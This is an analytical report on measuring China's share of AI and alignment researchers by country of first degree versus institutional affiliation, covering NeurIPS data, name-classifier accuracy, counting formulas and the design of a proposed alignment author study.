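### Why the ratio fell while the gap barely moved

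A growing share of NeurIPS authors began their studies in China, which tends to widen the gap between counts by origin and counts by institution. But the share of those authors working abroad has fallen, which tends to narrow it.

| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of these working outside China | 63% | 43% | 31% |
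| Chinese-origin authors outside China, as a share of all authors | 18% | 20% | 18% |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it. For 2019, "outside China" means at a non-Chinese institution. The number of Chinese-origin researchers abroad has grown about as fast as the conference, while the number who stay in China has grown much faster. The ratio of China's count by origin to its count by institution has fallen towards 1 because researchers who stay in China add to both counts and are now the majority of Chinese-origin researchers.

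The gap in each year is slightly smaller than the bottom row of the table because a few people trained elsewhere work in China. Hindustan Times reports that 97% of the 2025 authors working in China earned their first degrees there, while only 34% of those working in the United States had American first degrees. Counting by affiliation therefore gives nearly the number of Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in China or returned, whereas the count for the United States covers a much more mixed group.

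Carnegie reports that China had a "net loss" of 1,729 researchers in 2025, which is the difference between the 5,903 authors with a first degree from China and the 4,174 authors who worked there.

MacroPolo's older work suggests that the ratio was even higher before 2019. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* estimated that 2,788 of the 15,616 authors at a decade of NeurIPS conferences had first degrees from China (margin of error 10%), and that about 2,054 of those were working outside China (margin of error 19%). About 18% of the authors therefore came from China, but fewer than 5%, roughly 730 people, had studied and were working there.

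### Who counts as a leading researcher

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate for papers rather than a ranking of people. This group would include a first-year doctoral student who ran experiments for an accepted paper, but not a senior engineer at a company that doesn't publish.

China's share is much smaller under a stricter standard. For NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo compared the 113 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, whom it treated as the top 1% of talent, with researchers whose papers were accepted but not chosen for one. Ten of the 113 (9%) were Chinese-born by its definition, compared with about a quarter of the other group. All ten were at US institutions or about to join them, so a count by affiliation would have credited none of them to China.

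The estimate for the ordinary group was rough because MacroPolo looked up a random 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and scaled up the result. For the oral presentations of 2022 it coded all 955 authors, so there was no sampling error. *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), an article on the business site TMTPost, gives China's 2022 share as 26% by first degree and 12% by workplace. These figures appear to be for the oral group, since they are far below the 47% and 28% in the main sample. If so, China's share by origin was 21 percentage points lower in the more selective sample, about as large a difference as the 19 points between origin and workplace in the main sample.

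Graduate students are a large part of the main sample, and MacroPolo counts them at the university where they are studying. In its 2020 thought experiments, sending home all international students would have cut the number of students at US institutions by more than 60% and the total number of researchers there by nearly 20%, so roughly a third of those researchers were students. Sending home only the Chinese students would have cut the number of students by 32%, so Chinese students were about a tenth of all researchers at US institutions and more than a third of the Chinese-origin researchers there. Many of them had yet to choose where to take a job, though Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 researchers in the 2019 group were still at US institutions in 2025.

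Treating Hong Kong as part of China probably raises China's share of researchers by both origin and workplace. A graduate of the University of Hong Kong counts as Chinese-origin, and a professor there counts as working in China. MacroPolo doesn't publish a version without Hong Kong, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The Economist also questions how well NeurIPS represents the field's leading researchers. Scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies tend to publish their models and methods openly, while leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their results secret. If that is right, NeurIPS now overstates China's share of leading researchers, both by origin and by workplace. The distortion may also have grown since 2019, in which case some of the rise in China's share reflects changing publication habits.

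### Very little of the sample is alignment research

Carnegie describes the NeurIPS cohort as working on model capabilities, efficiency, compression and the transfer of knowledge between models, among other things. Alignment isn't on the list, and it would make up only a small part of any random sample. The LessWrong post counts 585 safety papers, or about 98 a year across three conferences. Even if all 98 had appeared at NeurIPS 2022, a random sample of 186 papers from that conference would contain about seven safety papers on average. One or two of those would be about alignment, going by the post's breakdown of topics.

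A sample of one or two papers can't show where alignment researchers come from. Applying the 47% to them would mean assuming that graduates of Chinese universities are as likely to go into alignment as into image recognition or efficient training. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. ChinaTalk reported from Beijing that alignment jobs are scarce there, so fewer Chinese graduates might choose the subject. But the shortage could also make those who do choose it more likely to move abroad. China's share of alignment researchers by origin would then be well above its share by affiliation, even as the two shares converge in the wider field.

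### The "Version 3.0" on MacroPolo's old website

MacroPolo shut down in 2025. A notice on its archived website read "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". By 2026, however, pages at the same address presented a new edition of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0". It names no authors, and nothing on it shows a connection to the people who made the earlier editions.

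The page's figures conflict with the original data. It gives the share of China-educated researchers who worked in China in 2019 as 16%, while the original sample has 37% at Chinese institutions. For the latest year it gives 11%, compared with 69% in Carnegie's study and 68% in The Economist's. Sampling error could not plausibly explain a difference of that size.

The description of the method is also inconsistent with the number of researchers counted. According to the page, the data cover every author of an accepted paper at three conferences, yet it lists 9,087 papers and only 4,622 researchers. NeurIPS 2022 alone had more than twice as many authors on fewer than a third as many papers. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives the share of top researchers trained in China as 47%, while the tracker page gives it as 38%.

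Someone has also replaced older material on the site. MacroPolo's article about China's AI talent base included a decade of data and stated margins. In its place is *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing — And Then Leaving* (2024), which has almost the same title but a different text built around the 16% and 11% figures. The new *Methodology* page lacks the original's sample sizes, margins of error and staff credits. A link to the site in an older article may therefore lead to numbers that weren't there when the article was written.

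None of the figures in the anonymous Version 3.0 can be used as evidence about Chinese researchers. Its name makes it more likely to be confused with Carnegie's own study, which Carnegie calls "v3.0". The quickest way to tell which one a writer has used is to check the share of China-educated researchers who work in China, which is 69% in Carnegie's edition and 11% in the anonymous one.

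## How reliably can a researcher's origin be established?

The best-known counts of AI researchers by origin use the country where each researcher earned a first degree, which Sheehan and Zhuang call "a rough proxy" for country of origin. Other analysts infer origin from names, or use birthplace, citizenship or self-reports. These methods can assign different origins to the same person, and each has its own pattern of errors.

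### What each method gets wrong

Suppose an analyst wants to count researchers who grew up in mainland China. The table shows which of seven hypothetical people each of four methods would count. The full-name method counts anyone with a common Chinese surname and a first name in pinyin, the mainland system for writing Chinese in Roman letters.

| Researcher | Grew up in mainland China | First degree | Full name | Birthplace | Citizenship |
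|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Zhang, from Shanghai, first degree from Michigan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, until naturalised elsewhere |
| David Yang, from Wuhan, first degree from Wuhan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until naturalised elsewhere |
| A Pakistani with a first degree from Tsinghua | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A Hong Konger with a local degree and a Cantonese spelling | No | If "China" includes Hong Kong | No | If "China" includes Hong Kong | Depends on passport and coding |
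| Someone surnamed Hsieh, from Taiwan, with a local degree | No | If "China" includes Taiwan | No | If "China" includes Taiwan | Depends on coding |
| Wei Tan, from Singapore, with a local degree | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Qing Yang, from California, first degree from Berkeley | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Counting by first degree requires each author's education history. It misses researchers who left China before university and counts foreigners who took their first degree there as Chinese. MacroPolo doesn't estimate the size of either group in its method note. Among researchers in the United States, the first group is probably larger, because Chinese students who go there as undergraduates are well placed to stay.

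Establishing a researcher's birthplace requires a biography, a survey or an immigration record. A count based on birthplace would include someone who left Chengdu at age two and did all their schooling in Toronto, but not someone who was born in Boston to visiting Chinese scholars and grew up in Beijing.

Citizenship data usually has to come from surveys or from visa and personnel records, which outside analysts rarely see. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a researcher who becomes an American citizen drops out of a count of Chinese citizens. The number of Chinese citizens in American laboratories can therefore fall even if nobody returns to China.

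Self-report avoids guesswork if the question is precise, but many people don't answer. Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, matched 259 authors to ORCID, a registry where researchers maintain their own profiles. Only 43 of them had listed where they took their bachelor's degree.

A researcher's answer also depends on how the question is worded. "Are you Chinese?" could be about ethnicity, citizenship or upbringing, so the Californian Qing Yang might reasonably say yes.

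### Inferring origin from names

Names are much easier to obtain, because they appear on every paper. The simplest method is to match surnames against a list. *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data* tested such a list on a Canadian health survey in which people had stated their own ethnicity. The list matched 899 of the 1,129 respondents who identified as Chinese (80%), and about 90% of all the respondents it matched identified as Chinese.

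Marriage makes only a small difference to how well a surname list identifies Chinese women. The heart study *Outcomes following percutaneous coronary intervention and coronary artery bypass grafting surgery* reports that another Chinese surname list identified 73.2% of married women and 76.7% of women who had never married.

But these tests measure ethnicity, not origin. In the first survey, 9.6% of the respondents who identified as Chinese were born in Canada, and the others could have come from the mainland, Hong Kong, Taiwan or Malaysia. Some surnames don't identify a single ethnic group. *Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health* describes a surname list that omits Ha, Jung, Ko, Lee, Lim and Tan because several Asian groups share them.

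Xie and Freeman narrow the search by checking that the surname is on a list of common surnames from China's Ministry of Public Security and that the first name follows the rules of pinyin. They count You Wang as coming from the mainland, but not John Wang. Spelling also separates out some people from Taiwan, where the surname Xie is spelled Hsieh.

The surnames on the ministry's list cover 84.8% of the mainland population, so the surname test misses about 15% of people there. The rule also misses people who publish under English first names, and it wrongly includes people born abroad whose parents gave them Chinese first names.

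Of the 43 authors who listed a bachelor's degree on ORCID, 40 (93%) earned it at a mainland university. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 98%. The check covered only authors the rule had already identified as Chinese, so it doesn't show how many Chinese authors the rule missed.

### How name classifiers work

A name classifier is a program that uses names with known labels to predict the label of a new name. *Ethnea* (Torvik and Agarwal, 2016) looks up the name, or the most similar names, in the medical database PubMed, finds the countries where authors with those names work, and converts the result into probabilities for 26 ethnicities.

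Newer classifiers use neural networks, which learn letter patterns and can classify names that aren't in the training data. Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, trained a language model to assign names to 99 countries, using 1.34 million names from academic papers. Ghorbanpour, Malaguth and Akbaritabar (2025), in *Differentiating Emigration from Return Migration of Scholars Using Name-Based Nationality Detection Models*, trained a model to assign names to 175 countries, using 2.6 million names and nationalities from Wikipedia.

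The training labels can also introduce errors. Ming and colleagues took each label from the author's institution, so a researcher from Shanghai who has published only from Princeton is labelled American. They found the name "Y. Wang" in 14 countries, with 56.5% of cases in China, and their model gives China a probability of about 55%. Many of the Y. Wangs in other countries presumably come from China too, which would make that probability too low for a count by origin.

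Ghorbanpour and colleagues left the United States, Canada and Australia out of their model's training data because people there have such varied names. The model therefore can't classify anyone as American, and it will probably classify an American-born researcher named Qing Yang as Chinese.

Independent tests also show large errors. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* (Sebo, 2023) found that the classifier NamSor got the country wrong for 27.3% of names. Excluding the lowest-confidence predictions cut the error rate to 19.5% but left 18% of people unclassified.

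In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) asked a simpler question: whether a name is Chinese. He built a set of rules from lists of surnames and pinyin syllables and compared the results with labels for 500,000 names.

| Method | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dunivin's rules | Chinese name or not | Found 91.1% of Chinese names; 89.8% of names it flagged were Chinese |
| NamSor, tested by Sebo | Country of origin | 72.7% correct |
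| NameBERT | One of 99 countries | 69.9% correct |
| Name2Nat, tested by Ming and colleagues | One of 99 countries | 46.7% correct |
| Ghorbanpour and colleagues' model | One of 175 countries | About 68% correct |

These results come from different sets of names, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the methods. Dunivin also warns that his comparison labels came from heuristics, not from people who had stated their origins.

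Much of the error comes from confusion between neighbouring countries. Ming and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which chose correctly 58.6% of the time among 99 countries and 79.1% among 12 broad groups. But the broad groups cannot separate mainland China from Taiwan or Singapore. Accuracy also varies with the population. *What's in a Name?* reports that classifiers correctly predicted the broad US Census racial or ethnic category for 47% to 86% of social science authors.

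A classifier can mislabel many individuals and still give a reasonable total. Dunivin's rules find 91.1% of Chinese names and wrongly flag 2.3% of other names. If the true share of Chinese names is *p*, the measured share will be

measured share = 0.911 × *p* + 0.023 × (1 − *p*)

If 10% of authors had Chinese names, the measured share would be 11.2%, and if 40% did, it would be 37.8%. In the first case, though, nearly a fifth of the authors flagged as having Chinese names would be flagged wrongly.

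Dunivin applied the rules to 48,129 papers that each used one family of language models. He found that 28.9% had a first or last author at a Chinese institution. Another 11.5% had no such author but had a first or last author with a Chinese name. He keeps the two groups separate and treats a name only as a sign of a possible cultural or linguistic link, not as evidence of nationality.

### When many authors share one name

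Pinyin on author lists leaves out Chinese characters and tone marks, so given names that look and sound different in Chinese can all become "Wei". A few surnames are also very common, and some journals print only initials. Ming and colleagues found about 17,000 names that appeared in more than one country, roughly 45% of them Chinese. *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (2021) also ranks Chinese names among the most ambiguous, along with English and Korean names.

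Shared names hardly affect a count based only on names, because the classifier will treat two authors called Wei Wang the same way. But a count based on where researchers earned their first degree requires finding the right Wei Wang. An analyst who picks the wrong LinkedIn profile will record someone else's education, and one who can't decide will probably leave the field blank. If blanks are more common for Chinese names, the count will understate the number of researchers from China.

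Career histories are even more vulnerable to errors in matching papers to people. NBER's *Measuring Academic Productivity of Chinese-American Collaboration* defines a returnee as a China-born author who has published from a US address and later from a Chinese one. A database can record a false return if it merges a Wei Wang at Stanford with another in Nanjing, or miss a real one if it splits one person's papers between two records.

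Some studies of migration infer a researcher's origin from the country of their first publication instead of from their name. Ghorbanpour and colleagues compared the two methods for researchers who had moved from the United States to China. In the latest period of their data, which end in 2020, 79% of these researchers had Chinese names but only 41% had first published in China. Someone who studied at Tsinghua and first published as a doctoral student at Princeton would count as American by first publication, so that method probably misses many people who are returning to China.

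### One study that counted by address and by name

Xie and Freeman (2019), in *Bigger Than You Thought*, used both methods to estimate China's share of world science. They used Scopus, a large database of journals, and gave China credit for each paper by this formula:

credit = α × (share of authors at Chinese addresses) + (1 − α) × (share of authors with Chinese names)

With α set to one half, address and name have equal weight. If a paper has six authors and the three with Chinese names all work in China, China gets half the credit. If those three all work abroad, China gets a quarter, compared with nothing in an ordinary count by address.

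To estimate how many papers had Chinese-named authors but no Chinese address, they randomly sampled 20,000 articles without a Chinese address from each year and applied an early version of their first-name rule. The results for 2016 were as follows:

| Measure | China's share |
|---|---|
| Address only | 18.0% |
| Address and name | 23.3% |
| At least one Chinese address or name | 34.5% |
| Address and name, with Chinese-language journals added | 36% |

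Adding names raised China's share by 5.3 percentage points, which is about the entire share of Germany or Japan. The third row is much higher because it uses a form of whole counting.

Including Chinese-language articles added nearly 13 percentage points to the study's headline figure of 36%, more than twice the effect of counting names. Scopus lacked about 1.6 million Chinese-language articles from 2016, roughly equal to the total number of articles it contained. Xie and Freeman counted each missing article as a fifth of a Scopus article, because articles in the journals that published them received about a fifth as many citations.

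The 5.3 points are hard to reconcile with the formula. About 17% of the articles without a Chinese address had a Chinese-named author, so such articles made up at most 14% of the total. At half weight they could add no more than 7 points, even if every author on them had a Chinese name. They would add 5.3 points only if about three-quarters of their authors had Chinese names, which seems high. Xie and Freeman may have given names full weight at this step. If they did use half weight, counting by name alone would put China's share at about 28.6%.

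These percentages can't be applied to alignment research, because the study covers journals in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics and excludes conference proceedings, where much AI research appears. Including names made China's share in the study 1.3 times as large as it was by address alone. At NeurIPS 2019, China's share by first degree was 2.6 times its share by institution. The gap between these two ratios is partly due to the study's formula, which gives China at most half credit for its researchers abroad.

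### The objection to counting people by origin

Origin counts can suggest that people belong to a country they left long ago. A US citizen who took a first degree in Nanjing in 1995 still appears in a count of Chinese talent. Counts based on names can even include people whose families have lived in California for generations. It is also easy to confuse origin with ethnicity. A Stanford study of returnees, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), defines a returnee as "an ethnically Chinese scientist" whose affiliation moves to China.

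Critics worry that such figures feed suspicion of researchers with Chinese backgrounds. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42% reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. They also describe high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. The survey shows the climate in which officials and employers read these figures, though it doesn't show that the figures caused any of this.

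Defenders of counting by origin can reply that the main talent studies use education records that researchers have published themselves, and that the studies report totals rather than judging individuals. Those totals help governments decide on visas and education. Sheehan and Zhuang, for example, argued for research grants, more certainty about visas and more investment in American high schools. They pointed to the high share of Chinese-origin researchers who had stayed in the United States and to signs that fewer new ones were arriving, neither of which an affiliation count could have shown.

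This reply is persuasive for large samples of education records but weaker for name classifiers, which label people who have disclosed nothing about their backgrounds. Anyone with a staff list can run the same software on it, and a wrong label that barely affects a national total could put an individual under suspicion.

Aggregate counts protect privacy less in a field as small as alignment. Nobody stands out in a table of thousands of NeurIPS authors, but a breakdown of alignment researchers by laboratory could describe a team of five whose members are easy to identify. Researchers who fear profiling might remove Chinese degrees from their public profiles. A count by first degree could then wrongly show them leaving the American workforce.

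## How far do the two counts differ on the same alignment papers?

There appears to be no English-language count of alignment or AI safety authors by origin, though one may exist in Chinese, so the typical difference between the two counts is unknown. On a single paper it can be large. For *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a paper on training language models, China's share is zero by affiliation and two-thirds by country of first degree.

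### The nearest existing studies

Studies of AI safety research tend to record where authors work. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship across 200 papers, 1,815 authors and 363 institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses fractional counting to credit academic institutions with 438 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, and companies with 255. Both analyse institutions rather than researchers' origins. Adding where each author earned their first degree would allow a count by origin from either dataset.

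Surveys give more direct information about researchers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared machine-learning researchers who had Chinese undergraduate degrees with those who had American ones on how familiar they were with AI safety and how much priority they thought it should get, but it covered machine learning in general. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, questioned about 125 people who work on alignment. Their write-up covers demographics and personality traits but makes little use of geography, and because respondents chose whether to answer, the survey can't stand in for a count of authors.

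Without a count, writers argue from examples. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* cites Jing Li, a core member of the OpenAI teams behind the image generator DALL·E and the video generator Sora. Li studied physics at Peking University before taking a doctorate at MIT. Brookings presents such careers as one way China's contribution to AI is often obscured. Neither product is alignment research, and the example shows only that an affiliation count can miss a Chinese education, not how often it does.

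### Three papers counted both ways

Three papers from 2024 illustrate how the counts work. They are not a sample, so they can't show the average difference.

*SimPO* presents a way to train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers, which makes it easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds that further training tends to move aligned models back towards their original behaviour.

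The table takes institutions from the papers and first degrees from the authors' own web pages. First degrees are coded only for *SimPO*. For the other two papers, which have 18 authors in total, the table gives the lowest and highest values the authors' first degrees could produce.

| China's share | Meng and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 3 | 8 | 10 |
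| Institutions | Virginia, Princeton | Princeton, Google DeepMind | Peking University |
| Affiliation, whole | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Affiliation, fractional | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Headquarters, fractional | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Origin, whole | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Origin, fractional | 0.67 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| First author, by affiliation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First author, by origin | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Last author, by affiliation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
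| Last author, by origin | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

*SimPO* has three authors, so each gets a third of the credit. Yu Meng lists the University of Virginia as an affiliation, and Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen list Princeton. Both universities are American, so China gets no credit by affiliation or headquarters under any scoring rule.

Meng's page lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Illinois in 2017. Xia has a bachelor's degree from Fudan University in Shanghai, and Chen was an undergraduate at Tsinghua. By origin, China's fractional share is 0 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67, and its whole count is 1 because at least one author has a Chinese first degree. China gets 0 under first-author counting, because Meng is listed first, and 1 under last-author counting, because Chen is listed last.

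The first-author result depends on the order of two names. The paper marks Meng and Xia as equal contributors, so an analyst could reasonably split the first-author credit between them, which would give China 0.5 by origin. If Xia had been listed first, an analyst who ignored the equal-contribution note would have given China 1.

First degrees don't show where the three authors learned to do research. Meng took a doctorate at Illinois, Chen took one at Stanford, and Xia was a doctoral student at Princeton. China's share by graduate school is therefore zero, the same as by workplace. Citing *SimPO* as evidence of a Chinese contribution to alignment means giving credit to two authors' undergraduate educations.

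The paper by Qi and colleagues has five authors at Princeton and three at Google DeepMind, who list no city. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and an American parent company, so the American fractional share is 0.625 if those three count as British and 1 if they count as American. China's share by affiliation is zero either way, assuming none of the three worked in China.

Across the three papers, China gets 1 unit out of 3 by fractional affiliation and between 0.67 and 2.67 by fractional origin. The origin range is too wide to be useful. Coding one more author's origin would narrow it by an eighth of a unit for the paper by Qi and colleagues, or by a tenth for the paper by Ji and colleagues.

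### Where the difference comes from

Changing from affiliation to origin can only raise China's share of a paper with no Chinese institutions, and it can only lower China's share of a paper written entirely in China. Under fractional counting, the difference for any set of papers is

origin share − affiliation share = *a* − *b*

where *a* is the share of credit that goes to Chinese-origin authors at institutions outside China, and *b* is the share that goes to authors at Chinese institutions who took their first degrees elsewhere. For *SimPO*, *a* is 0.67 and *b* is 0.

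Carnegie's data on NeurIPS 2025, a general machine learning conference, put 41% of authors in China, and 97% of those authors took their first degrees there. Authors who work in China but took their first degrees elsewhere are therefore only about 1% of the total, while those who took their first degrees in China but work abroad are about 18%. If alignment research is similar, almost all the difference between the two counts depends on how many Chinese-origin researchers write alignment papers abroad.

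None of the three papers in the table has authors in both the United States and China. For papers that do, China's share of the credit depends on the scoring rule as well as the authors' origins, as in the hypothetical four-author paper in the first section. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, the statement of research priorities by Bengio and colleagues, is an extreme case, though it isn't an alignment paper. At least five of its more than 100 contributors work at the Shanghai AI Lab or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Whole counting would give China one full credit, while fractional counting would give it less than 0.05 if those five were the only contributors at Chinese institutions.

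Across many papers, the scoring rule matters less. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) applied several rules to the same papers, always by address. China had at least one author on 16% of them, the first author on 12% and the corresponding author (the one who handles questions about the paper) on 13%. The American figures were 45%, 35% and 36%. Both countries lose about a quarter of their share when only the first author counts, so the ratio between them hardly changes. China's share of NeurIPS 2025 authors was 1.4 times as large by first degree as by workplace. This comparison mixes different sets of papers, but it suggests that choosing between affiliation and origin can affect China's position relative to the United States much more than the scoring rule does.

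### Why 21% and 38% can't be combined

ETO finds that 21% of AI safety articles have at least one author at an American institution. MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China. Multiplying the two gives 8%. Adding ETO's 12% for Chinese institutions gives 20%, which may look like an estimate of China's share by origin.

The multiplication fails because ETO counts articles and MacroPolo counts people. Suppose every American article had five authors and 38% of those authors were of Chinese origin. If Chinese-origin authors wrote only with each other, 38% of the articles would have at least one of them. If co-authors were matched at random, the figure would be 1 − 0.62⁵, or 91%. Under ETO's whole counting, China could therefore get credit for between 8% and 19% of the world's articles through its graduates at American institutions.

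Research on bias in AI systems shows how much counts of people and papers can differ. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 241 authors in China and 183 in the United Kingdom, but 60 papers from China and 79 from the United Kingdom. China had 32% more authors but 24% fewer papers because its papers had larger teams. Estimating each country's share of papers from its share of authors would therefore rank the two countries in the wrong order.

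Adding the 12% introduces a second error by counting some articles twice for China. ETO already counts an article with authors at both Princeton and Tsinghua in both its Chinese and American totals. If one of the Princeton authors studied in China, adding the 12% counts that article for China again.

The two figures also describe different fields. The 38% comes from machine learning as a whole, and Chinese-origin researchers in the United States may be more or less likely than their colleagues to work on safety. They would make up about 23% of safety researchers at American institutions if they were half as likely, and about 55% if they were twice as likely. ETO found that authors at Chinese institutions are less common in safety research than in AI research overall. Researchers who left China might follow the same pattern, or they might have left partly to work on safety.

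The years don't match either. ETO combines articles from 2019 to 2024, while the 38% comes from a single conference in 2022. MacroPolo's figure for 2019 was 27%, and using it would reduce the 8% to less than 6%. ETO and MacroPolo also differ in how they treat authors with several employers.

Solving these problems requires knowing what share of the credit on alignment papers belongs to Chinese-origin authors outside China. That share is unknown, and it can't be calculated without looking up who wrote each paper.

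### Choosing the papers

A proper count needs a list of alignment papers that doesn't favour either country. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is the most convenient starting point. It identified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and classed 398 of them (18%) as alignment training. Almost all the safety papers come from machine learning and language processing conferences, where authors normally list their institutions on their papers.

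The alignment training category is slightly too narrow to cover all alignment research. *Whose Safety?* puts control, scheming and deception in other categories, although research on whether a model pursues hidden aims is clearly about alignment. Including these topics would add few papers, since together with dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk they account for only 28. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 422 papers and is harder to classify. The paper by Qi and colleagues could count as alignment training or red-teaming because it studies both training and attacks. A good study would publish results for both a narrow and a wide definition of alignment, and would hide authors' names from the people classifying the papers.

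A count of conference papers also leaves out research that appears only as preprints, blog posts or company reports. One way to include it is to collect papers from known safety organisations, but the choice of organisations can determine the result. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added papers from some individual researchers and 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute. At least half of the 35 are Western, so a national count based on this list would probably understate China's contribution.

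A list of well-known papers carries a similar risk. *What holds AI safety together?* uses a collection that students built by hand from landmark papers, social media, the forum LessWrong and several reading lists, to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. One commenter suggested adding every paper from the organisations' own websites and expected this to produce 400 to 500 papers, including about 185 from the fellowship programme MATS. That would cover the English-speaking community better but leave out Chinese groups unless the students searched for them too.

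The Concordia AI database behind *The State of AI Safety in China* includes only papers with a substantial Chinese contribution. It can help check whether a list has missed Chinese papers, but adding its papers directly would inflate China's share. Any extra search should use the same rules for both countries, in both languages, and should select papers before anyone records an author's country.

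### Coding the authors

For each author on each paper, the study should record the institution, its city, the employer's headquarters, and the countries where the author earned their first and highest degrees. Analysts could then calculate every count in the table from one dataset.

The count by institution should use the affiliation listed on the paper, not the one on the author's current web page. Chen, for example, wrote *SimPO* at Princeton but spent the 2025–26 academic year at Thinking Machines Lab, a company. Moves like this matter most for researchers who link others in the field. In *What holds AI safety together?*, fewer than 10% of authors have different affiliations across papers, but they make up over 60% of the authors with the highest scores for linking others in the network.

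If an author lists two institutions, the study should split that author's credit between them. Fellowships need a separate rule because, as the students acknowledge, fellows may list the university where they are studying. A paper written during a fellowship in California could then count for Beijing or London. Recording both the listed institution and the fellowship's location would show how much this changes the result.

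First degrees also need rules for less common cases. The study should code Hong Kong and Taiwan separately, so that readers can include or exclude them, and mark degrees from foreign universities with campuses in China, such as New York University's in Shanghai. It should label its data just as carefully. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of authors at a language-processing conference, uses "country of origin" to mean the country of the author's institution, so readers could easily mistake its chart for a count by researchers' origin.

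Two people should code a random part of the sample independently, and the study should publish how often they agree.

### How many papers the study needs

Researchers could code either a random sample or all 398 papers. For a random sample of *n* papers from a list of *N*, the 95% margin of error for the average difference between the counts is about

1.96 × *s* / √*n* × √(1 − *n*/*N*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference from paper to paper. Suppose a third of all papers had the same difference as *SimPO*, 0.67, and the rest had none. The average difference would be 22 percentage points and *s* would be about 0.31. With 200 of the 398 papers, the margin of error would be about 3 points. The formula treats each paper as one unit, so it already allows for co-authors having similar backgrounds.

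Coding all 398 papers would remove the sampling error for this list and isn't much harder than coding a sample. The list would have roughly 1,900 to 2,600 author entries, assuming 4.7 authors per paper, as in MacroPolo's 2022 sample, or about 6.6, as in The Economist's 2025 sample. There would be fewer people than entries, because some wrote several papers. MacroPolo looked up about 1,800 authors for its 2022 edition, so a small team could do this.

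### Authors whose first degree is unknown

Missing data on authors' first degrees makes the result more uncertain than the number of papers does. If authors with known Chinese first degrees hold a share *k* of the credit, and authors with unknown first degrees hold a share *u*, China's true share by origin lies between *k* and *k* + *u*. If *u* is 10%, that range is 10 percentage points wide, however many papers the study includes.

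Authors' career histories are harder to find than their institutions. *The Elephant in the Room* coded 682 authors by hand and couldn't assign a country of institution to 32 of them (5%). For 185 (27%), it couldn't determine when they finished their doctorates. First degrees might be easier to find than doctorate dates, since MacroPolo seems to have lacked them for only about 9% of its 2019 sample. Carnegie's larger study had no career history for 60% of the NeurIPS 2025 authors, so without further assumptions, the Chinese-origin share of all the conference's authors could fall anywhere in a range 60 percentage points wide.

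The best use of extra time is therefore to look up missing degree information, starting with authors outside China, who probably account for most of the difference between the counts. Coders can check personal pages, CVs and doctoral theses, then write to anyone whose degrees they still can't find. They shouldn't fill the gaps by guessing from names.

The study could also give a single best estimate within the range, for example by assuming that authors with unknown degrees resemble those with known degrees at the same type of institution. It should report this estimate separately from the lower and upper bounds, because authors who don't publish a CV may differ from those who do.

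The published tables should list totals, not individuals' origins. *The Elephant in the Room* left out countries with fewer than five authors to protect privacy. An alignment count would need the same rule for laboratories.

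## Do alignment ideas flow from China to the West?

Some alignment ideas do flow from China to the West. In 2023, researchers at Peking University published BeaverTails, a dataset for making language models safer, and in 2024 an American institute used it to test a safety tool. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. In chemistry, American researchers cite work from China less often than comparable work from other countries, but no study seems to have checked whether this is also true in alignment.

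Even a careful count of authors can't show whether alignment ideas flow from China to the West. China gets no credit for *SimPO*, by Meng, Xia and Chen, if authors are counted by affiliation, and two-thirds of the credit if they are counted by origin, but neither count shows where they got the idea.

### Four routes

An alignment idea can connect China and the West in at least four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

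| Route | Direction of any idea flow | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese institution publishes work that Western researchers take up | China to the West | Affiliations, plus citations or records of use |
| Someone educated in China does the work in the West | China to the West, but only if the idea predates the move | Origins, plus a date for the idea |
| Someone trained in the West takes ideas back to China | West to China | Career histories, plus citations or records of use |
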